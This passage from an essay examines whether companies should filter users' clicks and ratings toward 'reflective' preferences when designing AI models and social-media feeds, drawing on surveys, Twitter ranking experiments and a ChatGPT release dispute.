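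Vague words give designers more room to decide what people meant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Companies that promise "helpful, honest and harmless" models have to choose among such meanings themselves. The usual way of training on human feedback doesn't help them choose, since it treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike. Even these written answers were probably quick, since they averaged 40 words and half the participants finished the survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes.

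Filtering does give designers power, as the objection says, but they already have a great deal of it without a filter. Staff at Twitter decided how much a reply should count, and staff at OpenAI decided to add the thumbs-up signal. A company that refuses to judge which reactions are reflective still has to decide how much each reaction counts.

A filter does add the danger that a company can use it to dismiss complaints. If Nora complains that the company is ignoring her because it ignores what she clicks on, it can claim to be following her reflective preferences and call her complaint unreflective. A company that earns money from advertising also has a reason to classify long sessions as something its users endorse.

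Edelman and colleagues propose replacing bare preferences with richer descriptions of people's values, which separate things like friendship and responsibility from addictions and fads. This would make a designer's assumptions easier to see and dispute, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as a fad.

Designers can sometimes avoid claiming to know what people really want. Northwestern University (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave some social media users a feed that showed less from extremely frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Over two months, these users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers were open about using a rule on content and limiting how much the most active people could dominate, so anyone who dislikes the rule can object to it directly.

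The two approaches can be hard to tell apart. To reduce the partisan hostility that remained in their third feed, Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile ones instead of at random. The new feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, with far fewer hostile tweets and no extra tweets from the reader's own side. Readers' ratings still came first, but with about twenty tweets and only three possible ratings, there were bound to be many ties, so the researchers' rule may have decided much of what people saw.

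The ChatGPT case is the best argument for letting designers overrule users, since the testers' doubts proved justified. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such doubts even when users' ratings look good. The same authority would let OpenAI's staff block a model that users like for good reasons.

Outsiders can partly check this power. Both studies of Twitter's ranking used browser extensions to collect people's feeds, so the researchers could compare what the company promoted with what its users said they wanted. Users could also have more control. Many platforms already have "show less" buttons and short surveys, but people often struggle to change their feeds with them, and companies receive far fewer survey answers than clicks. X could tell Nora how much more her replies count than her likes, and let her change that ratio. She would still be choosing among the reactions that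 X decides to record, and she might choose differently in the evening, but she would have more say over which of her reactions represent her.
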